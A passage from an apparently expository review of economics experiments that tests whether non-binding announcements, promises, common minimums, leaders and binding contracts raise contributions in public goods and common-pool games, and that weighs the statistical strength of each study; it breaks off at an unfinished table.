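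Even without enforcement, the common minimum did better than enforced individual pledges, by 52% to 45%. Schmidt and Ockenfels attribute the effect of unenforced agreements to people's reluctance to break promises or to exploit every chance to cheat. This explains why giving was above zero under all the rules, but not why the common minimum did better, since promise-keepers were presumably just as common in the groups that negotiated individual amounts. The difference is partly that people promised more under the common minimum, 78% against 65%. It may also be that each negotiator knew the others had agreed to the same number, which would matter to someone who wants to match what others give.

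Separate amounts for each member failed for a different reason, because only 43% of negotiations under enforcement ended in agreement. With unequal members, no list of amounts was obviously fair, and each member had an interest in a list that required more from the others. When negotiators did agree, the agreement averaged 87% of the best possible level, close to the 89% achieved with a common minimum.

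In a further treatment with enforcement, Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four members the same endowment and payoffs. Equal shares were then an obvious choice, and the separate amounts did about as well as the common minimum (58% and 57%). Individual pledges brought in 41%. The advantage of a common minimum over individually binding pledges shrank from 38 points to 16 in this treatment, which most resembles the ordinary public goods game. Slightly fewer people joined the negotiations, which may account for some of the drop.

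Every treatment included a negotiation, so none of these figures can show whether people gave more than they would have without one.

### Common minimums in groups that stay together

Schmidt and Ockenfels's players met new partners in every round, so nobody could respond to a particular person's broken promise. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision*, kept the same four people together for five phases of five periods each. They also tested the lowest-pledge rule in binding and non-binding forms and included control groups with no pledges.

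Each member received 100 experimental dollars per period. A dollar in the fund paid 1 to each of the four members, and a dollar kept was worth less the more a player had already kept, following the formula 4.4 − 0.04 × (dollars kept). A selfish player keeps 85 dollars and gives 15, because at that point another kept dollar is worth 1, the same as the player gets back from a dollar in the fund. The group earns most when everyone keeps 10 and gives 90, because at that point a kept dollar is worth 4, the same as the fund pays to all four members together. Alt and colleagues count a contribution of 15 as a cooperation rate of 0% and 90 as 100%, so a rate of 49% means giving about 52 dollars.

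In all but the ordinary game, a ratchet rule prevented members from giving less than they had in the previous period of the same phase. Alt and colleagues took the rule from the Paris climate agreement, which requires each new commitment by a country to go further than its last. In two treatments, members also proposed a minimum before each phase, and the lowest proposal became the group's minimum for the first period. In the binding version, everyone had to give at least that much. In the non-binding version, the instructions said that members should do so but let them decide how far to follow the suggestion.

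| Average cooperation rate (%) | First phase | Last phase | All phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 46.1 | 31.4 | 38.1 |
| Ratchet only | 34.7 | 19.1 | 24.5 |
| Ratchet with non-binding minimum | 48.6 | 30.3 | 34.4 |
| Ratchet with binding minimum | 41.9 | 54.8 | 49.3 |

The ratchet alone lowered cooperation. In the first period of a phase, members under the ratchet contributed at a rate about 34 points lower than in the ordinary game, and their later increases did not make up for it. A first contribution under this rule works much like an individually binding pledge, since it commits only the person who makes it, for the rest of the phase. These groups help fill the gap left by the missing control figure in the account of Chen and Komorita's experiments, because they show that a commitment binding only its maker can lead to less cooperation than no commitment.

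Kurzban and colleagues had more success when they let players raise their contributions but not lower them, probably because all the increases took place within a single 90-second round and players paid only their final contribution. A player who started low and waited for the others lost nothing, whereas in Alt and colleagues' experiment a low start cost the group money in every period it lasted.

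Adding a binding minimum to the ratchet doubled cooperation, from 24.5% to 49.3%. Cooperation was also 11 percentage points higher than in the ordinary game, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.095). No group had a minimum without a ratchet, so the experiment provides no direct estimate of the effect of a common minimum alone on the ordinary game. All the groups with a minimum played online, while most of the groups without one came from earlier laboratory sessions. Alt and colleagues found no significant difference between the two settings.

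Theory predicts that everyone will propose 90 when the minimum is binding, which would put the minimum at 100% on Alt and colleagues' scale. The actual minimum averaged 32% and levelled off at about 40% from the third phase on. Alt and colleagues think that participants needed time to learn how to use the rule. We would also expect a slow start if one confused or stubborn member can keep the whole group's minimum low.

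Under Schmidt and Ockenfels's enforced common minimum, negotiators committed to 89% of the best level. Differences from Alt and colleagues' design might explain the gap. Schmidt and Ockenfels's players could revise their proposals for three minutes while seeing what each proposal would earn, so a confused member had a chance to notice the mistake. Players who wanted no commitment could also stay out and leave the others to make one. In Alt and colleagues' groups, such players had to submit a proposal and could set a minimum of zero for everyone.

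Voluntary membership is not necessarily better overall. Alt and colleagues cite work by Astrid Dannenberg and two colleagues in which minimums raised cooperation particularly when they applied to all players, not only to those who had agreed to them. A voluntary rule may produce a more ambitious agreement that covers fewer people.

In the first phase, groups with a non-binding minimum cooperated at a rate of 48.6%, slightly above groups with a binding minimum and 14 points above those with the ratchet alone. By the last phase, cooperation had risen to 54.8% in the binding groups and fallen to 30.3% in the non-binding groups, about the level of the ordinary game. In that phase, members of the non-binding groups gave less on average than the minimum they had just chosen.

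Alt and colleagues traced the decline to broken agreements. For each member who gave less than the agreed minimum in one phase, the group's minimum in the next phase was about 8 points lower. Other members also exceeded the minimum by about 10 points less for each member who had fallen short. The reaction came mainly from people who had kept to the minimum at the start, as one would expect of conditional cooperators.

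The evidence comes from only 18 groups. Another possible explanation is that groups with more selfish members both broke more agreements and chose lower minimums, without members reacting to the broken agreements. But it would then be odd for the early compliers to show the strongest response.

Schmidt and Ockenfels found that contributions fell by only about two points per round, with or without enforcement, when the computer kept reshuffling the groups, so players could not learn who broke agreements and then meet them again. The promising result for an unenforced common minimum may therefore hold for a single agreement or for agreements among strangers, but weaken once people have seen the same partners contribute less than the minimum.

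## Do non-binding announcements raise contributions on their own?

Every group in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment negotiated, so their results can't show whether unenforced promises raise contributions. Several other experimenters have compared groups with and without an announcement stage, in which participants could send only a typed number or a ready-made sentence. Announcing a number alone has mostly not raised average contributions, and the experimenters who did find an increase usually changed something else as well.

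### Numbers compared with conversation

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, varied how Brown University students could communicate before they played the four-person game from the calculations above. The groups stayed together for ten periods. Some groups could not communicate. Some met in person for five minutes, before the first period only. Others used an anonymous chat room before periods 1, 4 and 7, and the rest typed numbers before every period.

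Each kind of group also had a version in which members could punish one another. After seeing the contributions, a member could pay 25 cents to take a dollar from another member's earnings. The table shows average contributions out of 10 dollars.

| Communication | All periods, no punishment | Last period, no punishment | All periods, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 1.94 | 6.93 |
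| Numbers before every period | 4.68 | 1.95 | 6.72 |
| Chat room, three times | 8.14 | 5.21 | 9.59 |
| Face to face, once | 9.62 | 7.81 | 9.77 |

Announcements typed as numbers made no difference to contributions on average, with or without punishment. The face-to-face groups gave nearly everything, and 25 of their 32 members still contributed all 10 dollars in the last period, when there was no future cooperation to protect. The groups that typed numbers had by far the most opportunities to communicate, so the amount of communication can't explain their poor results.

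About a quarter of the chat-room messages about the game discussed the best strategy, and most of the others expressed commitment to the plan or encouraged the group. Chat did not guarantee honesty, though. Contributions fell in periods 3 and 6, just before the next chat, and recovered afterwards. One player gave nothing in the period before a chat and then begged the others to believe it had been a typing error. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players free rode in these periods because they expected to repair the damage by talking.

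Wilson and Sell (1997), in *Liar, Liar*, tested numerical announcements in a repeated game and gave some players information about how the others had behaved in the past. They report that announcements combined with more of this information lowered contributions, and they conclude that distrust develops quickly in a group.

Other researchers describe Wilson and Sell's result differently. Bochet and Putterman call the announcements ineffective, while Berlemann and colleagues write that cooperation was higher with the announcements, at least when players knew about past behaviour. Wilson and Sell's own summary deserves more weight, but the accounts may be compatible. If information about past behaviour lowered contributions and announcements reversed only part of the drop, groups with both would contribute more than groups with the information alone and less than groups with neither.

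### What the numbers did inside the groups

An average effect of zero could mean that players ignored the numbers, as selfish players would if they knew the others were selfish too. Bochet and Putterman reexamined the Brown data to check.

Players revised their announcements in only about a fifth of the cases, but when they did, they moved towards the rest of the group. The estimates imply that a player who had announced 3 dollars more than the others' average came down by about 4 dollars, and one who had announced 3 dollars less went up by about 2.

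This evidence that the numbers weren't meaningless is weaker than it looks, because someone who replaces an extreme number with a random one will also tend to move towards the middle. If every number were random, we would expect revisions to close about three quarters of the gap between a player's number and the others'. Bochet and Putterman's players closed all of it, apart from a general drift downwards.

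Contributions are better evidence than announcements because they cost money. Players contributed about 30 cents more for each extra dollar they announced. They also contributed about 29 cents more for each extra dollar in the others' average contribution in the previous period. For each extra dollar that the others announced for the current period, they contributed only about 12 cents more, and that estimate was not statistically significant.

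Players thus seem to have relied more on others' past contributions than on their announcements, as we would expect of conditional cooperators who distrust non-binding promises. The link between a player's own announcement and contribution could reflect an aversion to breaking one's word or, more simply, that people who plan to give more announce more.

The announcements made the groups less alike. Bochet and Putterman found that, in all but one period, the three most generous of the 11 groups that typed numbers gave more than the three most generous of the 12 that did not. Among the three least generous groups of each kind, those with numbers gave less in all but one period. The coefficient of variation, which measures the spread between groups relative to their average, was clearly larger with numbers in eight of the ten periods. Bochet and Putterman could not test this formally because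 the periods are not independent, and with so few groups, some of the difference might be due to chance.

The wider spread fits Bochet and Putterman's expectation that high announcements would help some groups and hurt others. To test whether deception caused the harm, they measured how far each group's contributions fell short of its final announcements in periods 1 to 4 and compared this shortfall with its contributions in periods 5 to 9. Each dollar of average shortfall was associated with about 95 cents less in later contributions. Estimated later contributions were 6.67 dollars per member in a group with no early shortfall and 4.76 dollars in a group with a shortfall of 2 dollars.

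The link is strong, but it does not show that lies caused the later decline. Low early contributions themselves increase a group's early shortfall, and groups that start by giving little may simply continue to do so. Groups with more selfish members would also lie more and give less later. The calculation pools 22 groups, half of which could punish, because neither half was large enough to give a significant result alone.

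### Adding the words "I promise"

Bochet and colleagues had suspected that announcing numbers failed partly because players had not promised anything. The experimenters described the numbers as "possible" contributions, so a player who typed 10 and gave nothing might not have felt dishonest. Bochet and Putterman therefore gave new groups a prewritten promise to contribute a specific amount. After exchanging numbers, each player chose whether to make the promise, and the other members saw that choice.

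Players might otherwise have kept their promises because they thought the rules required it, so the experimenters told them that "the computer will not prevent you from typing in a different amount." Students chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this sentence in every session, and Bochet and Putterman worry that it sounded like permission to lie.

When nobody could punish, the option to promise did not significantly raise contributions, which declined much as they had without it. Contributions in the 11 groups that could promise did not differ significantly from those in groups that could only type numbers (p = 0.65) or in groups that could not communicate (p = 0.235).

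Bochet and Putterman's working paper is inconsistent on this point. In the introduction they write that promises increased cooperation even without punishment, but in the abstract and results they report no significant effect, and the tests support that result. In the abstract of the 2009 journal version, they attribute efficiency gains to promises only when discussing the threat of punishment. With so few groups, the tests could still have missed a modest benefit from promises.

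Promises did help when players could also punish. Groups that could do both contributed more and earned more than groups in any other treatment, though some of these differences are only marginally significant. In the comparison with groups that could punish but not communicate, for example, the p-value was 0.023 for contributions and 0.068 for earnings.

The gain in earnings is the more notable result, because punishment by itself raised contributions without raising earnings. Groups that could punish but not communicate earned 12.52 dollars per member per period, against 12.85 in groups that could do neither. Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished person money, and about a fifth of the punishment fell on people who had given more than their group's average.

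Players appear to have punished broken promises in themselves. Breaking a promise drew an estimated 4.12 dollars of punishment beyond what the low contribution alone would have drawn, while falling short of an announced number drew 3.18 dollars. When Bochet and Putterman estimated the two effects together, a broken promise drew 2.92 dollars and a missed announcement 1.59. These joint estimates are imprecise because players often promised the same number they had last announced.

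In groups that could announce numbers and punish but not make promises, each dollar a player contributed below the announced number drew only about 19 cents of extra punishment. That alone would not deter players from giving less than they announced, since they gained 60 cents from each dollar withheld, but players also punished low contributions regardless of what had been announced.

Players in these groups could also announce punishments before contributing. A player whose announced contribution was not the highest in the group raised it by about 36 cents for each dollar of punishment the others threatened. In the journal version, Bochet and Putterman argue that these free warnings can replace some costly punishment, but that efficiency rises only when players can also send promises.

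### Experiments that found a gain

Berlemann and colleagues ran classroom experiments in Dresden with groups of five, ten rounds, 10 tokens per round and a marginal return of 0.5. Players contributed an average of 4.29 tokens without announcements and 4.19 when they announced a figure but learned only the group's totals. The average was 4.77 in a third treatment, where players turned to face one another after each round while the experimenter read out what each had announced and contributed.

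Exposure also made players more honest. They overstated their contributions by an average of 1.46 tokens when they saw only totals, and by 0.43 when the experimenter read out individual figures.

Berlemann and colleagues report that the gain of about half a token is highly significant, but their test compares individual contributions from only four groups per treatment. Players in a group influence one another, so 200 decisions by 20 people provide much less evidence than 200 independent decisions would. The totals-only treatment showed no significant gain from announcements, but an earlier experiment by Michael Berlemann with the same design did.

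The comparison also leaves the cause of the gain unclear, because Berlemann and colleagues did not run a treatment in which the experimenter read out contributions that nobody had announced beforehand. Hearing one's contribution read aloud while facing the group might raise giving even without a prior announcement.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues likewise found higher contributions when players had to announce an amount and the experimenters also made their contributions public. People who gave more were more honest, and players responded to truthful announcements by being more truthful themselves. Bazart, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2022), in *Promoting socially desirable behaviors through persuasion and commitment*, cite the same experiment as evidence that a public announcement has no significant effect on average contributions. Both descriptions can be correct if contributions rise only when the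 announcement is combined with public contributions.

Evidence from trust games also suggests that observing past behavior matters more than announcements. In a trust game, one player decides whether to hand money to another, the allocator, who can then share the proceeds or keep them. Bracht and Feltovich (2009) found that cooperation rose substantially when players could observe the allocator's previous decision, while cheap talk had little effect.

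#### Pledging after others have pledged

Koessler (2022), in *Pledges and how social influence shapes their effectiveness*, let participants pledge to contribute to a public good in the way that was best for the group, and varied what they knew when they decided whether to pledge. Those who knew that most of the others had pledged tended to pledge too. Experimenters could help a majority form by using people's earlier behavior to choose the order in which they asked them.

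According to Koessler, people changed their behaviour after pledging whether or not they had previously been socially oriented. This result is more encouraging than the one from Brown, where students could announce any number from 0 to 10. Koessler's participants instead accepted or declined a pledge to do what was best for the group. Knowing that a majority had already accepted may also reassure a conditional cooperator more than seeing four numbers that everyone can still change.

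Offering people the chance to promise is not always enough to change their behavior. Bazart and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment by Koessler and others in which this offer left tax compliance unchanged.

#### A promise made once, for thirty periods

Bazart and colleagues asked for a promise only once, before the game began. They put 200 people in Strasbourg into fixed groups of four for 30 periods, with 20 tokens per period and a marginal return of 0.4. Ten groups played the ordinary game. In each of the other four treatments, ten groups received a sheet of paper before the first period.

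| What the sheet asked of players | Average given (% of endowment) | Decisions to give nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 26 | 40 |
| Read that contributing increases the group's welfare | 53 | 16 |
| Say privately whether they considered contributing important for that reason | 45 | 28 |
| Sign a private commitment to contribute, or decline | 38 | 20 |
| Sign the same commitment, with the answers shown anonymously to the group | 50 | 10 |

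Commitments disclosed to the group nearly doubled contributions, from 26% to 50% of the endowment. All 40 players agreed to commit, so every group learned that all four members had promised to contribute. When commitments stayed private, 75% of players agreed, and the increase over the whole game was not statistically significant.

The signed private commitment looked more successful when Bazart, Lefebvre and Rosaz first reported the experiment in *Promoting socially desirable behaviors* (2019). They described all four sheets as significantly effective, and their results list 300 observations per treatment, one for each group in each period. In the 2022 version they compare ten group averages per treatment, which is sounder because a group's contributions in one period depend heavily on those in the period before.

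The promise raised contributions, but groups that only read about the benefits of contributing gave 53%, which was not significantly different from what the promise groups gave. Every sheet that asked for an answer also mentioned the group's welfare, so players who signed a promise received the same persuasive message. The experiment therefore can't show what a promise without that message would have achieved.

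Some of the gain may have come from players guessing what the experimenters wanted. Bazart and colleagues tried to limit this by having research assistants hand out the sheets, tell players they were free to refuse, and leave the room as soon as the game started. But the sheet praised contributing, which was still a strong hint about what the experimenters wanted.

The promise did affect the pattern of giving. It led to the fewest decisions to give nothing (10%), but the information sheet led to the most contributions of the full 20 tokens. Bazart and colleagues point out that players promised to contribute without naming an amount, so a player who gave one token had kept the promise and the group could not complain that anyone had broken it. They suggest that a commitment to a specific amount might achieve more, although the specific promises at Brown brought no significant gain without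 punishment.

Contributions also fell more slowly over the 30 periods in the two treatments with a signed commitment than in the ordinary game. The private commitment made little difference in the first ten periods, but from period 10 onwards groups in that treatment gave 34% of their endowment, compared with 19% in the ordinary game.

### Why the results differ

No single difference between these experiments accounts for all the results, and most of them changed several things at once.

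Repetition gives players time to discover that others don't keep their word. This could explain why some groups at Brown broke down, but not why announcing numbers brought no gain overall. In period 1, before anyone could have broken a promise, groups that typed numbers gave $6.57 and groups without communication gave $6.29. The chat groups gave $9.33, and the face-to-face groups gave the full $10. Players in the numbers groups apparently put little weight on the announcements from the beginning.

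A promise that people make once may affect contributions more than a number they type before every period. The Strasbourg groups that exchanged promises gave much more than the ordinary groups even in the first period, but so did the groups that had only read the information sheet. An experiment could separate the effect of repetition from that of the message by varying how often the same players made the same promise.

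**Stressing that promises may be broken** could have weakened the promises at Brown. Bochet and Putterman cite David Sally's 1995 analysis of earlier experiments, which found more cooperation where the experimenter had explicitly suggested that players might make promises. Players may take promises more seriously when the experimenter suggests making them than when the experimenter explains how to break them. However, Berlemann and colleagues told their players that announcements were not binding, and contributions still rose when the experimenter read out each person's figures. Contributions can therefore rise despite the warning, but none of these experimenters compared groups with and without it.

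Wording seems to matter less than Bochet and colleagues first thought. The promise sentence was explicit and named an amount, yet it did not reliably raise contributions unless players could punish. Bazart and colleagues mention a more solemn statement, an honesty oath that raised cooperation in a one-shot public goods game run by Hergueux and others. The oath did not mention contributing, so it probably didn't work by telling people how much to give. Chen and Komorita's explanation, that a pledge helps only when it carries some commitment, fits the Brown results better than the Strasbourg ones.

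Visibility must involve more than seeing each person's contribution, because the Brown students saw individual contributions in every treatment, including the one without communication, and numerical announcements still didn't raise contributions. But the letters that identified members changed every period, so a player who lied could start the next period without a bad reputation. In Dresden, the players knew whose announcements and contributions the experimenter was reading out. A public reputation may make people more careful about what they announce, and it gives others better grounds for believing them.

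Visibility can also lower contributions if people lie anyway. Wilson and Sell's players had information about past behaviour and gave less, which suggests that a record helps only a group whose members mostly keep their word. Groups like the Brown ones that began with large shortfalls might do worse if everyone could track the liars from one period to the next.

Punishment has the clearest support as a condition for the promise sentence to work, because Bochet and Putterman ran the same promise stage with and without it. Numerical announcements did not raise contributions even with punishment, since groups with both gave 6.72 dollars and groups with punishment alone gave 6.93. Some non-binding messages work without punishment. The Strasbourg players could not punish one another, and the students who talked face to face gave almost as much without punishment as with it.

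## Does binding work better than words when people act in turn or can sign a contract?

When everyone announces a pledge at once, as at Brown, each player has to guess what the others will actually give. If one member pays first, the others have less to guess, because they see that money in the fund before they decide. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs protects members in another way, because nobody can end up as the only person bound. Binding might therefore help more in these settings than when everyone pledges at once.

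But making commitments binding can also make people commit less, as it did when Schmidt and Ockenfels's negotiators pledged their own amounts. Experiments that compare words with binding commitments show how many people decline to bind themselves.

### Leaders who pay and leaders who announce

Pogrebna and colleagues compared leaders who had to give or keep their €10 first with leaders who only announced a plan. Their 72 participants in Berlin played in groups of three that stayed together for 20 periods, and each euro given returned two thirds of a euro to every member. Each member earned €20 if all three gave and €10 if nobody did. A lone free rider earned €23.33 and a lone giver €6.67.

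In the control treatment, all three members chose at once. In the other two treatments, the computer picked a new leader at random in every period. Members kept the same identifying letters throughout, so followers could remember who had kept their word.

| Average per period (€) | No leader | Leader pays first | Leader announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's announcement | – | – | 8.06 |
| Leader's contribution | – | 5.13 | 4.25 |
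| Each follower's contribution | – | 6.00 | 7.21 |
| Contribution of all members | 3.33 | 5.71 | 6.23 |
| Leader's earnings | – | 16.33 | 18.21 |
| Each follower's earnings | – | 15.45 | 15.23 |

Because a gift was always €10 or nothing, these averages also measure how often leaders announced or made one. Leaders announced a gift in about 81% of periods, but when they had to pay first, they gave in only 51%.

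The incentives account for much of this gap. Paying costs a leader €3.33 net, and each follower who gives as a result brings the leader €6.67. A selfish leader therefore gains by paying only if the payment adds, on average, more than half a gift from the two followers together. An announcement is free, so the leader gains if it persuades anyone to give.

Leaders acted against their announcements in 63 of 160 periods (39%). In 62 of those periods, they had announced a gift of €10 and then kept the money. Judging from the averages, leaders promised a gift about 129 times, so they broke nearly half of those promises. The overall rate is lower because it includes periods in which leaders announced they would give nothing, and those announcements were almost always true.

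Leaders who announced a contribution profited from free riding, earning nearly €2 more per period than leaders who contributed first. Followers earned about the same in both treatments, because higher giving by the other follower made up for what the leader held back. Leaders and followers earned more than the €13.33 average in groups without a leader.

Six of the 24 participants in the announcement treatment never contributed anything, and each of them misreported their plans in at least half of the periods they led. Followers contributed more when the leader had broken fewer promises. Players also gave less in the period after a leader broke a promise, even though the computer had drawn a leader again. A broken promise thus damaged trust in the next leader as well as in the person who broke it.

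Having a leader who either paid first or announced a contribution slowed the decline in giving but did not raise its starting point. Over the first six periods, average contributions were €6.11 without a leader and €6.53 in both treatments with one. Over the last six, they were €1.52 without a leader, €5.21 when the leader paid first and €4.86 when the leader announced. Announcing did better than paying first only in the middle of the game, when contributions averaged €7.03 against €5.47 in periods 7 to 14.

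Pogrebna and colleagues report that both kinds of leadership raised contributions significantly (p < 0.001). Their tests treat the 160 observations per treatment as independent, though there were only eight groups, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

In the worst case, 20 periods from one group would carry no more information than a single period, and a rough calculation puts the standard error of the difference between announcing leaders and no leader at about €1.55 per person instead of €0.35. The difference of €2.90 is nearly two standard errors even then, so the gain from having a leader is probably real. But the €0.52 advantage of announcements over payments is only a third of the worst-case standard error, and eight groups per treatment cannot establish which kind of leader does better.

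In *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, Dannenberg (2015) compared leaders who contributed before the others with leaders who made a non-binding pledge before everyone contributed at once. Contributing first significantly raised cooperation, while pledging had only small effects. This held both when she imposed a leader on the group and when players could choose whether and how to lead. Her result is a good reason not to infer from the Berlin experiment that a leader's non-binding pledge works as well as a contribution.

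### A leader who can write freely

Words have a much larger effect when leaders can do more than state how much they intend to give. Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, let one randomly chosen member of a four-person group write a message to the other three, who could not reply. Each member had 25 units per period, the marginal return was 0.4, and groups stayed together for ten periods. Some leaders could write before every period and others only before the first.

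According to the revised version of *Leading by words*, groups without messages gave 57% of their endowment at the start and 19% at the end. Groups with a leader started at about 90%, whether the leader could write once or ten times. In the ninth period, they still gave 85% with repeated messages and 83% with a single message. In each of these two treatments, ten of the 18 groups gave their full endowment in every one of the first nine periods. These comparisons use one average per group, so they don't have the weakness of the Berlin tests.

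Only two of the 36 opening messages contained a promise about the leader's own contribution. Most leaders proposed an amount, usually the whole endowment, and stressed that everybody had to give it. Many also worked out what each member would earn. In the four single-message groups that never settled into full cooperation, the leaders had left out the proposal to give everything, the earnings calculation, or both. Because the leaders chose their own words, we cannot tell whether the earnings calculations persuaded people or whether the leaders who made them differed in other ways.

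Free text did not protect one group from a dishonest leader, who gave less in the first period than he had asked the others to give. The group recovered and gave everything for three periods, until he tried to free ride again and contributions collapsed.

The messages also raised average contributions from 6.9 to 14.6 of the 25 units when people played only once and had no reputation to build. That comparison covers only eight groups per treatment, and three of the eight leaders did promise an amount.

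None of these leaders could make a binding commitment, so the experiment does not show how one would have compared with words. It does show that the small effect of a non-binding pledge in Dannenberg's experiment does not generalize to everything a leader might say.

### Contributions that can only rise

In the countdown experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, all players could lead and follow at the same time. Each of the five players had 50 tokens, and a token in the group fund paid a third of its value to every player. In one version, players could only add tokens to the fund, so their additions were binding, while in the other they could also withdraw tokens until the clock stopped.

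Some players who could withdraw tokens bluffed by showing a large contribution for most of the round and taking it back in the last few seconds. Only the groups that could raise but not lower their contributions avoided the usual decline over the ten rounds. Their average contribution was not significantly higher (p = 0.27), but the way contributions changed from round to round differed significantly (p < 0.05). As with the leaders in Berlin, commitment seems to have been better at sustaining cooperation than at creating it.

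Even when players could only raise their contributions, groups contributed only moderate amounts, perhaps because some players could see that others were being generous and free rode on them. In the second experiment, with 100 new participants, half the groups saw only the lowest current contribution and half saw only the highest. Within each half, some groups could only add tokens and others could also withdraw them.

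Neither the upward-only rule (p = 0.65) nor the information (p = 0.32) significantly changed the average over all ten rounds. But contributions rose from round to round in groups that had both the upward-only rule and the lowest figure, and fell in the other three versions.

In groups with that combination, players could raise the total together at little risk. Suppose the lowest contribution is 20 tokens. A player who goes to 21 loses two thirds of a token and gets back a third of a token for every other member who then adds one, so the player breaks even once two others follow. In the successful groups, players kept their own contributions about one token above the lowest, and the lowest contribution rose.

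But only three of the five groups climbed in this way, reaching 60% to 100% of the endowment in the later rounds. The other two sank below 10%. A single player who stays at zero keeps the visible figure at zero, so the others have no evidence that anyone else is giving. One member of a failed group, who gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds, wrote afterwards that they had played the dominant strategy, the choice that pays a player most whatever the others do.

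Under the lowest-pledge rule, one low pledge can also hold back the whole group, but a selfish player has no reason to make one. In the upward-only game, a selfish player gains from adding tokens only if others respond by adding more, so one player who doesn't expect that response can stop contributions from rising.

### Partners who can leave and strangers who cannot

Some commitments are to a relationship rather than an amount. Deer and Bayer (2016), in *Pledges of Commitment and Cooperation in Partnerships*, studied pairs who played a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.8 and 100 units per player per period. After every four periods, either partner could end the partnership and find a new one, using information about how much the available players had recently given.

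In most treatments, partners could also pledge commitment to each other. The pledge took effect only if both made it, and it did not specify how much either would contribute. It mattered because ending a committed partnership cost money in some treatments. The 314 participants were split among six treatments. One matched partners at random, and contributions in it averaged 53. The table shows the other five. The shares of committed pairs can be calculated from the average contributions.

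| Cost of ending a committed partnership | Pairs committed (%) | Given by committed players | Given by uncommitted players | Given by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge available | – | – | – | 72 |
| None | 94 | 78 | 58 | 77 |
| 400, paid by the partner who leaves | 61 | 67 | 75 | 70 |
| 200 for each partner | 28 | 82 | 68 | 72 |
| 400 for each partner | 25 | 86 | 75 | 78 |

Fewer pairs committed when a breakup could cost more to a player who had not caused it. Nearly all pairs committed when leaving was free, about 60% when only the leaver paid, and about a quarter when both paid.

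The committed pairs who shared the cost gave the most, but this does not prove that the cost made them generous, because players who already trusted each other were probably the most willing to accept it. Average giving across all players is a fairer measure, and a shared cost of 200 each did not raise it.

Making only the leaver pay seems to have backfired. Committed players in that treatment gave 67, less than uncommitted players in the same treatment and less than players who could not pledge at all. Deer and Bayer argue that a player whose partner would have to pay 400 to leave could give less without much fear of losing the partner, and that the partner then gave less too, so the two stayed in an unproductive relationship.

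The apparent success of the highest shared cost is harder to interpret. Three quarters of the pairs in that treatment were not committed and so faced no cost, yet they gave 75, compared with 68 among uncommitted pairs when the shared cost was 200 each. Contributions were already higher in the first four periods, at 76 compared with 57. Players may have given more at the start to win a partner's commitment, or the two treatments may have attracted different people.

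Deer and Bayer report that free pledges and the highest shared cost both raised contributions significantly above the treatment without pledges. Their tests, like the Berlin ones, treat the same participant's behaviour at different times as independent observations, although each treatment had only three sessions and partners mixed within each session. The gain of about five units is therefore modest evidence.

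Pledges have done worse among people who cannot choose their partners. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Binding Promises and Cooperation among Strangers*, repeatedly divided a group of strangers into random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round. Players could send public messages that amounted to binding promises about how they would play, but cooperation did not increase.

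*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three economists, apparently describes the same experiment. In its abstract, they wrote that cooperation "suffered" when people could publicly commit themselves. In the later version they claim only that cooperation did not rise, which is the safer conclusion.

The result is surprising because selfish people can sustain cooperation in an indefinitely repeated game, unlike in a game with a known last round. They cooperate only as long as others do, and the prospect of losing future cooperation deters cheating. Promises did not help, possibly because a player who has publicly promised to cooperate can no longer threaten to stop cooperating. The next partner can then exploit that player without risking immediate retaliation.

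### Contracts that need every signature

A contract can remove this danger by binding either everyone or no one. *Binding Contracts, Non-Binding Promises and Social Feedback* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2020) compared such a contract with a non-binding promise in a common-pool game, in which people cooperate by holding back from damaging a shared resource instead of by giving.

Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, a player divided 100 units between a sustainable investment that paid 5% and a damaging one that paid 35%. Every unit in the damaging investment cost each member of the group 0.02 units in that round and in every later round. A unit put there in the first round therefore earned its owner 0.30 more than the sustainable investment would have, but cost each member 0.20 over the whole game, or 1.00 for the group. Five selfish players would earn 800 units each, while five players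 who always chose the sustainable investment would earn 1,050 each.

Przepiorka and Diekmann explained the dilemma to all participants before play began. In the contract condition, group members could then sign an agreement that took effect only if all five signed. It authorised the computer to put everything into the sustainable investment in all ten rounds. In the promise condition, each member could promise to do the same voluntarily. Everyone could see who had signed or promised.

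In the first experiment, 45 of 60 players (75%) signed the contract, but it took effect in only four of 12 groups (33%). That is slightly more than we would expect by chance, because if each player signed independently with a probability of 75%, all five members of a group would sign about 24% of the time.

| Condition | Average sustainable investment (% of endowment) |
|---|---|
| No contract or promise | 26 |
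| Promise available, all players | 35 |
| Players who promised | 44 |
| Players who did not promise | 25 |
| Contract available, all groups | 54 |
| Groups in which the contract failed | 31 |

The contract doubled cooperation on average, but nearly all of the gain came from four groups that reached 100% cooperation. Where the contract failed, cooperation did not differ significantly from that in groups that never had one. Players who had signed a failed contract cooperated slightly less than those who had refused, but the difference was not significant. They had offered to be bound together with the others and apparently felt no obligation to cooperate without them.

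A promise created more of an obligation. The 32 players (53%) who made one cooperated significantly more than those who did not. Their cooperation started about 20 points higher than that of players who had no chance to promise, but it fell faster and was no higher than anyone else's in the last three rounds. Part of the difference may arise because cooperative people are more willing to promise. The fairer comparison includes everyone in the promise condition, whether or not they promised. On that comparison, cooperation rose from 26% to 35%, but the increase was not significant.

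Part of the final decline in cooperation may have raised the group's earnings, because damage done late in the game has few rounds left to reduce them. In round eight, a unit in the damaging investment costs the group 0.30, exactly what it earns, and in the last two rounds it costs less. A group that switched to that investment at the end would therefore earn more than one that kept its promise throughout. But cooperation among those who made promises fell from the start, when the damage was still large.

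The second experiment tested the contract again and had similar results. Of 30 players, 23 signed, and the contract took effect in three of six groups. Przepiorka and Diekmann also tested ratings, which let members approve or disapprove of one another's choices after each round. Ratings that only the recipient could see had no effect. When the whole group could see each member's score, cooperation rose from 28% to 45% without a contract, about half the gain from offering one.

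### Fewer commitments, better kept

Binding rules out broken promises in all of these designs. In most of them, it also changes how much people are willing to commit.

| Commitment | Made when not binding | Made when binding |
|---|---|---|
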